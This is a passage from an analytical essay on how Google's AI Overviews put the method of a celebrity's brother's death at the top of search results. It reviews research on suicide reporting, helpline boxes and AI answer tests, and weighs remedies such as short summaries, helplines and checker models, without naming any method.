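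Even if the effect were much larger, researchers would struggle to separate the influence of the coverage from that of the death itself. People also hear about a celebrity's suicide from friends and social media, and some may be affected by the death however carefully newspapers report it. The comparison with accidents and illness in South Korea rules out ordinary grief as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of a suicide from the effect of reporting it. Newspaper strikes come closer to doing so, because suicides still happen while the newspapers aren't covering them. Domaradzki lists strikes among the circumstances in which a few studies found fewer suicides.

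Searches found no study that measured suicides or suicidal thoughts after people had read AI summaries of news about a suicide. The BMJ analysis excluded research on Google searches because that research could not separate people looking for help from people looking for harmful material. Newer work on AI measures the text rather than its effect on readers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for instance, examines when the summaries appear, what they cite and how faithfully they reflect their sources. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) analyses the content of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide.

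The closest research on tone is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), which compared news articles with summaries from three AI browsers. It found that 34.8% of the negative articles got a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of the neutral ones got a more negative summary. This is mildly reassuring, because a calmer tone may make a death seem less dramatic. But a neutral sentence can still name a method, and may do so more clearly than an emotional article that mentions it ten paragraphs down.

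### Caution without proof

Google need not wait for a study before leaving the method out of its summaries. A summary without the method would have answered Agius's question completely. If naming it carries even a small risk of contributing to a death, and readers lose almost nothing without it, omitting it is the better choice. The research on celebrity suicides makes that risk plausible, which is enough to support this argument.

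There is also a little evidence that restrained reporting helps. In South Korea, suicides rose less after a celebrity's suicide once the government had issued new reporting guidelines in 2013, although Ha and Yang point out that the celebrities who died before and after that date were different. Fink and colleagues mention that suicides in the Seattle area hardly changed after the singer Kurt Cobain died in 1994, when reporters held back the details and repeated messages about prevention. The national pattern may have differed.

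The most recent review of guidelines, *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about their benefits. It combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines were released, the share of stories that avoided describing the method rose by about a third. Only three of the studies counted suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about whether guidelines save lives. Scotti Requena and colleagues nevertheless judge that guidelines are "unlikely to cause any harm", which is most of the case for following them as a precaution.

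Because the Daily Star had already published the method, Google might have protected few people by omitting it, but the newspaper's report hardly added to the drawbacks of leaving it out.

Caution about methods need not justify removing almost anything else, including the fact that a death was a suicide. Without that fact, readers would miss something central about the death, and relatives might feel that the subject was shameful. The evidence that general reporting does harm is also much weaker than the evidence about celebrities and methods. Leaving out the method is harder to defend when someone types "how did Paul Flack die", because the summary then withholds part of what the person asked for, and the justification depends more heavily on a risk that nobody has measured.

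## How an AI summary moves a detail from a news story to the top of the page

Google cited Metro, which gave the cause of Paul Flack's death in its third paragraph, and The Times, which by Thursday 2 July did not give it. Yet Google's summary gave the method in its first two paragraphs. A language model can produce that result without inventing anything, just by taking a detail from a long article and putting it in a short answer.

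### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's software first decides whether a search should get an AI Overview. Google's *AI features and your website* says one appears only when the company's systems determine that it is "additive to classic Search". Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) says the company also needs "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and tries to keep Overviews off searches about "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". Google has not published the list of topics or the thresholds, so outsiders can only run many searches and count the results.

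*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, examined 55,393 trending US searches from March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the questions but only 9.5% of the other searches. For three-word searches that were not questions, like "Caroline Flack brother", the figure was 12.6%. Nobody outside Google knows why the search about Flack's brother produced an Overview. A big news event may raise the odds. Of the trending searches collected on 2 April, the day after NASA launched Artemis II, 32.1% produced an Overview, compared with 13.7% over the whole period.

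Once Google has decided to write an Overview, its software may run several related searches, a technique the company calls "query fan-out". In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said the system retrieves results for each search and combines them into one answer, according to Search Engine Journal.

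Google has not disclosed which extra searches, if any, it ran for "Caroline Flack brother". They could plausibly have included his name, age and cause of death. If the software searched for the cause of death, it was searching for information that Agius had not requested.

The pages come from Google's index, its stored record of the web pages its software has visited. Google's ranking systems pick out relevant pages, and a customised version of Gemini, the company's language model, writes an answer from them and cites them. This process is called grounding. Xu and his co-authors found that 29.8% of the cited domains appeared nowhere on the first page of results, so *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a synthesis of the sources that appear below the Overview. Fan-out may explain some of the difference, since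 each extra search has its own results.

Finally, Google lays out the answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) notes that a desktop screen shows up to three sources beside the text, but a phone may not show any until the reader presses "show more". Some Overviews have opened at full length since August 2026, according to SE Ranking's *Google's AI Overviews*, so text that was once hidden behind that button may now be visible immediately.

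Google's public documents do not explain the steps that mattered most in the Flack case: how the model selects its first sentence, which facts it leaves out, and how it matches a link to a statement.

Google presents grounding mainly as a protection against invented facts. Its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* says that the company built the summaries to "only show information that is backed up by top web results". This would not have prevented the Flack summary, because newspapers had published the details, and a more accurate system could have produced the same answer.

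### An invented example

Suppose a fictional singer's brother dies, and three newspapers report the opening of the inquest. All three publish the same detail, D, about the method of death.

| Article | Position of D | Words before D |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper A, 400 words | Subheading | 12 |
| Newspaper B, 500 words | Third paragraph | 90 |
| Newspaper C, 450 words | Second paragraph, until an editor removes it three hours later | 60 at first |

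Someone types the singer's name and the word "brother". Google retrieves A, B and the first version of C, and the model has about 60 words to explain what happened. It might begin with "The singer's brother, who was 50, died on Sunday by D", so the detail now comes after ten words.

The editor of Newspaper B may have put D in the third paragraph to make it less conspicuous. The model can use D without keeping it there, because it writes a new text in an order that suits the search. For the search "What happened to him?", a natural opening sentence gives a name, a date and a cause.

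The length of the answer matters even more. If the model put D at the end of its 60 words, D would still come earlier than it did in Newspaper B. In a summary that short, the model can make D inconspicuous only by leaving it out or moving it behind the "show more" button.

The three articles also agree on D, which makes it look well supported, although all three reporters heard it at the same hearing. Google does not disclose whether a fact is more likely to appear in a summary when several sources repeat it. If so, a detail could reach the summary because many newspapers printed it, even if each tried to play it down.

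The promotion of D is easier to excuse because Newspaper A had already put it near the top. But the model could write the same sentence using only B and the old version of C. D would then be the first thing a searcher read, even though no editor had given it a prominent position.

The model could instead write that the man had died at 50 and that the inquest would resume in the autumn. Nobody seems to have measured how often Overviews move sensitive details to the top like this, so the example shows only that it can happen.

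### Why Google might have cited The Times for missing details

There are at least three possible explanations for Google's citation of The Times, and the public evidence does not establish which is right.

Google may have used an older copy of the story. Its software has to revisit a page before the index reflects an edit, and Google tells website owners that this can take "anywhere from several days to several months". Google probably revisits a national newspaper far more often, but less than two days passed between the first reports and Tobitt's search on the Thursday morning, so even a short delay would have been enough to leave the older copy in the index.

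Xu and his co-authors had a similar problem with weather forecasts. They collected the cited pages hours or days after Google had written its summaries, and the temperatures had changed by then. Their software then marked the summaries as unsupported, even though Google may have reported the temperatures correctly at the time. A news story edited after Google summarized it could cause the same mismatch.

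Another possibility is that Google saved an answer and reused it. Companies that run language models often save, or cache, some of their work to reduce costs. Xu and his co-authors mention that this may happen with trending searches, but offer no evidence that Google did it. Agius and Tobitt saw similar but not identical summaries, which is slight evidence against a single saved answer lasting from Tuesday to Thursday. An answer saved on the Wednesday would fit what they saw.

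Alternatively, the model may have taken the details from another publisher, such as Metro, and attached links to both newspapers. Citation errors are common enough to make this believable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 7.0% of the claims in Overviews appeared in none of the cited pages and that another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. But it checked each claim against all the cited pages together, so a claim with one correct link and one wrong link would have counted as supported. The figures therefore don't show how often Overviews attach a wrong link alongside a correct one.

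Even an archived first version of the story would not show whether Google used an old copy of the page or a saved answer. Finding out would probably require Google's own records. The difference matters to an editor who wants to remove a detail after publication. If Google used an old copy, the newspaper could ask it to revisit the page. If Google was showing a saved answer, a new visit might change nothing until that answer expired. If the information came from Metro, The Times could not have removed it from the summary by changing its own story.

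### From avoiding hard news to Top Stories

Google launched AI Overviews across the US in May 2024, and people soon shared absurd answers, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. In its blog post about these errors, Google said, "we aim to not show AI Overviews for hard news topics", because freshness and factuality matter for those topics.

Google later became less clear about this. In the March 2025 edition of its explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google said that Overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. The May edition omits that sentence. The deletion doesn't prove that the policy changed, because that same month Jaffer Zaidi, Google's vice president of news partnerships, told a publishing conference that Overviews were "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries". Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews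 Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) quotes his remark.

Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student in Australia, analysed more than 17,000 results pages from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the searches about politics and political news produced an Overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Many of these searches concerned politicians or long-running issues, and searches for political news often got a sparser format. The overall figure casts doubt on the idea that Google excludes all news from Overviews, but it provides little evidence about stories that broke an hour earlier.

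By March 2026, Search Engine Roundtable was reporting that Overviews appeared on breaking news "more and more", although it gave only two examples. Other evidence suggested that Google was still limiting them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found them on 7.5% of trending politics searches and 16.3% of trending entertainment searches. In mid-May, *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) still described it as a "fact" that Google did not use Overviews on breaking news. The same article reports that they appeared for 26% of the searches in which The Independent's news pages were visible, though those pages include older stories.

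Eleven weeks later, Tobitt (2026) gave a different description in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reporting that Google was increasingly using Overviews to summarise breaking news. In June, Google began placing Top Stories, its row of links to news articles, inside some Overviews instead of underneath them. According to the search analytics company NewzDash, 17.5% of Top Stories boxes in the UK appeared inside an Overview in the 30 days to 28 July. For entertainment news, the figure was 31.5%.

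Those percentages count Top Stories boxes, so they don't show how many news searches produce an Overview. Tobitt also cites an estimate by Semrush, another analytics company, that 47% of all Google results pages have an Overview, far above the 13.7% in the spring study. But Semrush covers every kind of search, while more than half of the trending searches were about sport. Neither figure measures the rate for British searches about a recent death.

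The Flack searches took place during this change. Neither Agius nor Tobitt mentions a Top Stories box inside the summary, and in Tobitt's search the method appeared above the links to publishers. The new layout would have helped only if the Overview had been shorter. When Tobitt tried it in July with a search about social care, only one introductory sentence appeared above the newspaper links. Even one sentence could include a method, and so could the headlines below it.

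Google may never have classed "Caroline Flack brother" as hard news. Journalists normally use the term for serious, timely subjects such as politics and crime, and news about a television presenter's family might count as entertainment. The software could also have treated the search as a biographical query about Caroline Flack, who died in 2020. But Google's reason for avoiding hard news applied here, because the story was hours old and a coroner had not yet established how Paul Flack died. The exclusion for "highly sensitive" topics also seems to cover a reported suicide. Google has not explained why neither policy kept the Overview off the page.

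### What prominence means on a results page

A newspaper editor makes a detail prominent by putting it on the front page, in a headline or early in a story. Search results have no fixed front page, because Google assembles them after someone types a search. A detail's prominence there can be defined by how little someone must read, scroll and click to reach it.

By that measure, the method was very prominent in the Flack summary. Tobitt read at most two paragraphs to reach it, and didn't have to scroll past a link or press anything. A searcher had to choose the Metro story, open it and read to the third paragraph to find the cause of death.

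*‘Devastating’ potential impact of Google AI Overviews on publisher visibility revealed* (Ponsford, 2024) reports on a test of 3,300 search terms that mattered to publishers. When Google showed an Overview, the first ordinary result moved down by an average of 980 pixels, about one full screen. The test took place in the US in May 2024, and Google has changed the layout since.

Prominence also depends on how many people stop at the summary. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which produced an Overview, so they may have misclassified some pages that had changed in between.

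They also could not prove that the Overviews caused people to click less, because people may use Google differently when they ask the kind of question that tends to produce one. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, but an experiment gives stronger evidence. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports one with 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer. A browser extension randomly gave each person either normal Google or a version without Overviews (Agarwal, 2026, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*). PPC Land reports the revised results from June 2026.

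Press Gazette reported British figures from Sistrix, a search analytics company that estimated clicks on the first result from January to April 2026, and from the Daily Mail, which examined 5,000 search terms that it targets.

| Source | What it counted | Without an Overview | With an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits with a click on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits that ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |
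| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on ordinary results | Baseline | 39.8% fewer |
| Sistrix | Clicks on the first result | 27% | 11% |
| Daily Mail, desktop | Clicks when the Mail ranked first | About 13% | Under 5% |
| Daily Mail, mobile | Clicks when the Mail ranked first | About 20% | 7% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some count clicks on any result and others only clicks on the first. But they all show fewer clicks when an Overview appears, and the experiment makes it unlikely that the kinds of searches that produce Overviews explain the whole difference. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, disputes the broader decline, saying that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next, according to Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*. Total clicks could stay stable even as people click less per search if they now search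 more often.

In the study, only 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. If 1,000 people had seen the Flack summary and behaved like the Americans in the study, about 80 would have clicked an ordinary result, 10 would have clicked a cited source, and roughly 910 would have clicked neither. Hardly anyone would have discovered that The Times no longer had the details. People might behave differently when they read about a death, but no study has looked at that.

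Even when there was no Overview, people saw only what was on the results page in 85% of visits, without clicking a result. For most searchers, then, an Overview replaces a list of headlines and short extracts, not an article they would otherwise have read. Whether that makes a method more prominent depends on what the headlines contained.

### The same detail in different places

A sentence that names a method gives a reader the same information at the top of an Overview as in the third paragraph of an article. At the top, more people see it, and they have chosen to read less before reaching it. No study has compared how the two positions affect readers, so the case against the top position rests mostly on the larger audience. Moving the sentence behind the "show more" button would therefore reduce exposure without making the sentence itself any safer.

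Whether the method of death belongs in the first line depends partly on the search, since it does answer someone who typed "how did Paul Flack die". Fan-out can blur the difference between searches, because the software may turn a vaguer one, such as "Caroline Flack brother", into that specific question and answer both.

Removing the Overview would not necessarily have kept the method off the results page. If the first link had carried a headline naming the method, Agius would have seen it at least as quickly. The Daily Star had put the method in a subheading, and Google often displays a line or two of a story beneath its link.

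On a results page without an Overview, a method reaches the top only if a publisher has put it in a headline or in text that Google chooses to extract. The searcher also sees several headlines together, some of which may leave it out. An Overview can take a detail from deep inside an article and present it as part of a single answer.

### Did the searcher ask for it?

Google could reply that people see these summaries only when they search. A newspaper's front page reaches readers who only wanted the football scores, whereas everyone who saw the Flack Overview had typed Caroline Flack's name. Many of them probably did want to know how her brother died, since the cause is an obvious question when a 55-year-old dies suddenly. Google also has to guess what people mean by a three-word search.

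The guess doesn't justify the level of detail, even though it may well have been right for most searchers. Someone who asks "How did he die?" may just want to know whether it was illness, an accident or suicide, and a cautious sentence about a reported suicide answers that without naming the method. Agius was only asking whether Flack's brother had died.

Wrongly including the method also does more harm than wrongly leaving it out, because someone who wants more can search again or open an article in a few seconds, while someone who didn't want the method has already read it. Agius could not have used her Google settings to avoid the summary in advance. Google says on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that people cannot turn the feature off. It offers a filter that displays only web links, but people have to select it after they search, when the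 Overview may already be on the screen.

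## What a safe answer to the same search would contain

A safe answer to "Caroline Flack brother" could have been three sentences long:

> Paul Flack, Caroline Flack's older brother, died in hospital in Norwich on 21 June 2026, aged 55. Police did not believe the circumstances were suspicious. An inquest has opened and will resume on 23 October.

Google could have put the Samaritans number, 116 123, directly below its answer. A language model can easily write a safe answer, and Google has put helplines on some of its results pages since 2010. But it designed most of its protections for people who search during a crisis, and a search for news about a death contains few signs of one.

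### Searching in a crisis and searching for news

Someone in a crisis may type that they want to die, search for a way to do it, or ask for help. Software can recognize those warning words and respond before it retrieves any pages. "Caroline Flack brother" contains no such words, and most people who typed it were probably curious or upset by the news. The risky material was in the newspaper stories that Google retrieved and in the answer its model wrote from them, so a safeguard that examines only the search would miss it.

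The same person may make both kinds of search, though. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a trial of helpline advertising, cites research which found that people searched for suicide in the 60 days before an attempt, but also for ordinary subjects such as divorce and alcohol use. *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* cites a study in which 22.5% of young adults in the UK used the internet to look for content about suicide or self-harm. Most of those who visited harmful sites also visited sites offering help. Neither finding is about celebrity news, but both suggest that Google can't tell vulnerable people from curious ones by a three-word search.

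### Google's help box

Google shows a help box, a panel with a crisis helpline, above the results of some searches. In the UK it gives the Samaritans number. *Algorithms without frontiers?*, by Scherr, Arendt and Haim, traces the box to a Google employee who raised the subject of suicide inside the company.

Google has described this and its other safeguards in letters to two English coroners. Coroners send a report to anyone they believe could prevent similar deaths, and the recipient has to reply. *Regulation 28* (2024) is Google's reply to a report on a woman who had used a harmful website before her death, and *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025) is its reply to a similar report. In both letters, Google pointed out that the coroner had not established that the person found the site through Google Search.

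The letters list much the same measures. Google shows the help box, ranks sites that promote suicide lower and ranks charities higher. It also restricts "Search features", such as the suggestions that drop down as someone types, which must not contain material that could "directly facilitate serious and immediate harm". The 2024 letter adds that Google removes individual pages from its results after a valid legal request, and the 2025 letter adds that it keeps a filter locked on for users it knows to be children.

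Neither letter mentions AI Overviews. The omission is unsurprising in the February 2024 letter, which came three months before the American launch. It is more noticeable in the December 2025 letter, although the coroner had asked about a website, not summaries. An AI Overview is presumably a Search feature, so the rule about serious harm should cover it. But Google's example of forbidden material is content that promotes self-harm or gives instructions for it, and a newspaper's account of how someone died may do neither, so the model could repeat the account without breaking the rule.

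In the 2024 letter, Google also says it tries to avoid showing people "shocking or potentially harmful results that they are not explicitly seeking", a broader aim that fits the Flack search better. Agius was shown the method when she was checking whether a man had died.

### Does the help box appear for celebrity deaths?

*Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing* (Arendt, Haim and Scherr, 2020) reported a direct test. Software imitating a human user opened a browser with no history, typed a randomly chosen search term into Google and recorded whether the help box appeared. Over one week in April 2019, it made 137,937 searches in German through connections in Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland.

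Some of the terms had nothing to do with suicide. Others were requests for help or suggested that the searcher wanted to die. The rest were the names of seven well-known people who had died by suicide, with and without a German word for suicide.

| Search | Germany | Switzerland | Austria and Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "suicide" alone | 53.3% | 49.6% | Never |
| Terms suggesting a wish to die | 22.3% | 16.6% | Never |
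| Terms asking for help | 5.0% | 4.8% | Never |
| A celebrity's name, with or without "suicide" | Never | Never | Never |

None of the software's 55,307 celebrity searches brought up the help box. In Germany and Switzerland, someone who typed the word for suicide had a roughly even chance of seeing a helpline, but it never appeared when "Robin Williams" was added. Arendt and his co-authors think Google was most likely matching searches against a list of exact phrases. Such a list would also have missed "Caroline Flack brother", which contains neither the word suicide nor the name of the man who had just died.

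The test has limits. Arendt and his co-authors did not run it in the days after a celebrity's death, when Google might behave differently. The test is also more than seven years old, and the help box appeared far more often in English than in German at the time.

The later study by Scherr and colleagues used the same kind of software to run 1.6 million searches in 17 countries in March and April 2021. In the UK, the help box appeared for 93.3% of searches suggesting a wish to die and 37.6% of those asking for help. The second figure is less certain, because a run earlier in March found about 68% across English-speaking countries. The help box had clearly become more common in most countries since 2017. But the 2021 study did not include celebrities' names, and nobody seems to have repeated that part of the earlier work, in English or with an AI Overview on the page.

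### Does the help box change what people do?

In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) examined records of suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Of the people who clicked on a helpline notice, 38.6% later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click. The P value was .42, so a gap at least this large would turn up 42% of the time if clicking made no difference.

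The abstract presents that P value as a result about displaying the notice, but the results section links it to clicking on the notice. This matters because someone can read a phone number and ring it without clicking.

There is less evidence about the effect of showing the notice. Bing showed it in the US and the UK but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so in Bing's records the notice's effect is hard to separate from differences between the countries. Comparing Bing with Google is more useful, because Google did show the notice in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In Hong Kong, 75.0% of Google users searched about suicide again, compared with 69.6% of Bing users. In Taiwan, the figures were 75.5% and 80.1%. The differences point in opposite directions, and either could easily be chance.

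The study did not measure phone calls, suicidal thoughts or deaths. Someone who called a helpline, felt better and then looked up suicide prevention would have counted as searching again. People who click on a notice may also be in more distress than those who ignore it, which could hide a benefit. Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm, that any good effect on later searches is small, and that search engines should keep showing them. They also found that people who saw a larger share of suicide-prevention pages in their results were more likely to look for prevention information afterwards, so the links below a help box may matter too.

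The American suicide helpline reported 9% more calls after Google introduced the help box in 2010. Scherr and his co-authors call this anecdotal, since nobody knows what else changed over the same months. The main argument for showing the box after a search like Agius's is that it has almost no downside and might help someone.

### Tests of Google's AI answers in 2026

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, tested Google's AI search between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old in the San Francisco area. Its report, *Google Search* (2026), gives separate results for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot within Google Search that people normally have to choose to open. The nonprofit recorded 2,624 interactions, 652 of them about mental health, and judged that 214 of the prompts it gave each feature clearly called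 for a helpline or medical referral.

| Test | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a helpline or referral when a prompt called for one | 58% | 77% |
| Responded suitably to explicit suicidal statements | 71% | 96%, explicit and indirect together |
| Responded suitably to indirect suicidal statements | About 50% | Included above |
| Fully accurate about news a few days old | About 75% | About 75% |
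| Rejected a question based on a false premise | About 50% | About 80% |

At a rate of 58%, AI Overviews missed about 90 of the 214 prompts. Common Sense Media wants at least 95%, arguing that an unnecessary helpline does no harm while a missed crisis can be fatal. To support the claim of no harm, it cites research on asking people whether they feel suicidal, which is a little different from showing them a phone number. Cheng and Yom-Tov's finding of no harm is more relevant.

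Google saw a draft and told the researchers that it had changed some of the responses. After publication, it disputed the charity's claims in a statement to Android Authority (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses, though it says they have no influence over the results.

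None of the seven sets of tests covered news of a suicide. The 58% is how often AI Overviews noticed distress in what someone had typed. Agius expressed no distress in her search, so the figure doesn't measure her chance of seeing a helpline.

AI Mode uses earlier searches from the same session, while AI Overviews treats each search as new. Someone who typed a despairing sentence and then "Caroline Flack brother" would therefore get an AI Overview that took no account of the first search. Google could fix this by linking people's searches, but it would have to keep and analyse some very private information. If Google left the method out for everyone, it would not need to work out who was vulnerable.

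The accuracy figures are another reason to keep the answer short. Common Sense Media found that when the AI features got recent news wrong, they usually had the general story right and the details wrong. A summary of a death that leaves out the method could still give the wrong age, date or cause, and each extra detail adds another chance of error.

### The Guardian's findings and Mind's earlier complaint

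Mind had criticised AI Overviews six months before the Flack case. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into Google's health summaries. Stephen Buckley, Mind's head of information, said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice", according to Search Engine Journal. Google disputed the examples and the conclusions. Mind then announced a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health. Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* describes it as the first of its kind.

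Buckley mostly complained about wrong information, which was not the main fault in the Flack summary. A second Guardian story, from February, is closer because it concerns where Google places information. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that medical summaries carried no warning when they first appeared. Readers had to press "show more" and go to the end to find one, in smaller and lighter type, according to the version in the Irish Examiner. Google had said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Even if the full text does so, that could be little use to someone who reads only the opening.

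A helpline number in the same place would have the same weakness, because readers of the summary Tobitt saw would have come across the method at least twice before they reached the number.

### Four possible answers

Google had at least four ways to respond to "Caroline Flack brother".

| Answer | What the reader gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | Headlines and extracts from several publishers | A headline or extract may name the method |
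| A short summary confirming the death | An immediate answer to Agius's question | A factual mistake; no help for a distressed reader |
| The same summary with a helpline | The answer and somewhere to turn | A factual mistake; the helpline may hint at a cause that the coroner has not established |
| A full summary with the method | Most of what newspapers have reported | Imitation, distress and premature certainty |

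Links alone would have served Agius quite well. The Irish Examiner reported in its headline that Caroline Flack's brother had died aged 55, which was all she wanted to know. She could also have seen that several publishers were reporting it, which is a better check on a rumour than one machine-written paragraph. But Google would have been relying on publishers to choose their words carefully, and neither the Daily Star in its subheading nor TMZ in its headline did so.

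A short summary saves the reader from piecing the facts together and can include the police's position, which some headlines left out. The main danger is that the summary will be wrong. If Google's systems get a quarter of recent news stories at least partly wrong, they will sooner or later give a false detail about someone's death, or confirm a death that has not happened. Google should write the summary only when several reliable reports agree on the basic facts, and otherwise show links.

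Adding a helpline improves the short summary in nearly every respect. Under the World Health Organization's reporting guidelines, which Scotti Requena and colleagues reproduce, the media should say where people can find help and take particular care when reporting on celebrities. But a suicide helpline listed under an "unexplained" death will lead most readers to assume it was a suicide. STV News took that risk when it ended its careful report with four support services. Google could reduce the risk by offering the number to anyone upset by the news.

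Google should also take the helpline number from a fixed, checked list instead of letting the model generate it. Common Sense Media found both AI features recommending an American eating disorders helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

Including a charity's phone number matters more as fewer people visit its website. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) reported in August that AI summaries of health searches were taking visitors away from charities' websites. A summary that paraphrases a charity's advice but omits its phone number could leave a reader worse off than a plain link would.

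The full summary has one advantage: it also addresses how Paul Flack died. Some people will want to know this and may find a vague answer evasive. For them, Google could add that some newspapers had reported the death as a suicide and that a coroner had yet to decide. That is accurate and enough for most purposes.

The best choice was therefore the short summary with a helpline, or links with a helpline while the facts were still uncertain. Google could have shown either on the Tuesday night.

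### Withholding summaries on some subjects

The simplest technical remedy is to write no summary for certain subjects, as Google says it already tries to do for "highly sensitive" ones. But if the software looks only at the words someone typed, it won't recognise the Flack search as sensitive. It would do better to look at the pages it has retrieved. Several recent articles that mention a death, an inquest and the Samaritans number, which careful newspapers include, are a strong sign of a sensitive subject, whatever the search was.

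Google's response to the Guardian's January investigation shows the weakness of blocking particular searches. The newspaper had found misleading summaries about normal liver blood test results. Google stopped showing them for some of the exact questions, but slightly reworded versions still produced summaries at first, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Those summaries also disappeared within hours of the newspaper's follow-up story, TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reported. People could have asked about Paul Flack in dozens of ways, so removing the summary for one three-word search would have achieved little.

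A rule against any mention of suicide would block too much. It could remove summaries about helplines, bereavement support or the Flack family's charity events, and leave a distressed person with nothing useful. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, AI Mode responded to an indirect suicidal statement with only a list of links, two of them to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts.

*The Goldilocks Zone*, a 2025 test of five AI tools, put 30 suicide-related queries to each. Of the 150 answers, 19% came with a notice that the user had violated the tool's policies, which is unpleasant to read if you are asking for help. Only 24% included a crisis number, and 29 of those 36 answers came from Google's Gemini, which gave no violation notices. Google evidently knew how to attach a helpline to an answer by 2025, but only six of Gemini's answers included supportive content.

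### Checking the draft before anyone sees it

Google could instead let the model write a summary and have a second model check it against reporting guidelines before it appears. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of check on newspaper stories. Two students and two language models scored 40 Israeli articles against the World Health Organization's advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement with each other was 0.92. ChatGPT-4's agreement with the two students was 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude Opus's was 0.73 and 0.78, though today's models are much stronger than either.

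Those scores compare totals across 13 criteria, so a model could agree well overall and still be poor at spotting methods. The relevant criterion also asked whether an article described the method "in detail", so a sentence that only named it might have passed. A checker for AI Overviews would need the stricter Samaritans rule, because a large part of the complaint about Google was that it named the method at the top of the page.

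Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026), in *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, went further and had the system rewrite the articles. Across 120 stories in English, Hebrew and French, average compliance with the guidelines rose from about 45% to about 85%, and new human raters confirmed the improvement. That is encouraging, but Levi-Belz and Elyoseph give no separate figure for methods and don't report whether the rewritten stories stayed accurate.

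Suppose Google drafts 10,000 summaries about recent deaths, and 500 of them name a method. A checker that catches 95% of those 500 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would stop 475 bad summaries and let 25 through. It would also flag 475 harmless summaries, so half of its alarms would be false.

Elyoseph and his co-authors worry that false alarms would make journalists stop trusting the tool, and they recommend that a trained person review whatever it flags. Nobody can do that in the second or so before a search result appears. But a false alarm does a searcher much less harm than it does a journalist. If Google replaced each flagged draft with a three-sentence version, 475 people would lose some harmless detail, so Google could make the checker too strict rather than too lenient.

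### Keeping up with edits

When a newspaper removes a method from its story, Google's answer may still include it. Google could recheck the cited pages frequently in the days after a death, discard saved answers quickly, and drop any statement that the cited page no longer supports.

This would have fixed the puzzling citation of The Times, whichever explanation for it is right. It probably wouldn't have removed the method, because the model could have generated the same sentence from other newspapers' stories. Refreshing works only when every publisher deletes the detail, or when Google treats one newspaper's deletion as a reason to check the others.

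### What publishers can do

According to Google's guide for website owners, publishers can control what Google's AI features show from their pages by using settings that block extracts, limit their length or exclude a marked passage.

Few publishers seem to limit extracts from stories like this. The page code of IBTimes UK's *What Happened to Caroline Flack's Brother?* (2026) permits extracts of any length. Tobitt's July article about Top Stories has the same setting, which suggests that this is a common default and not a decision about a particular death.

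If a publisher blocked extracts from the whole page, the story's link would appear without any text beneath it. The publisher would probably lose readers, and Google could still take the method from a competitor's story. Excluding only the sentence that names the method is more precise, but an editor who has identified that sentence could delete it instead. Excluding it makes more sense in an inquest report where the detail explains the coroner's conclusion. The newspaper could keep it in the article, where readers have the context, and out of the search results.

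An editor who responds to a bad summary by adding a setting or editing the story has to wait for Google to revisit the page.

### Waiting for complaints

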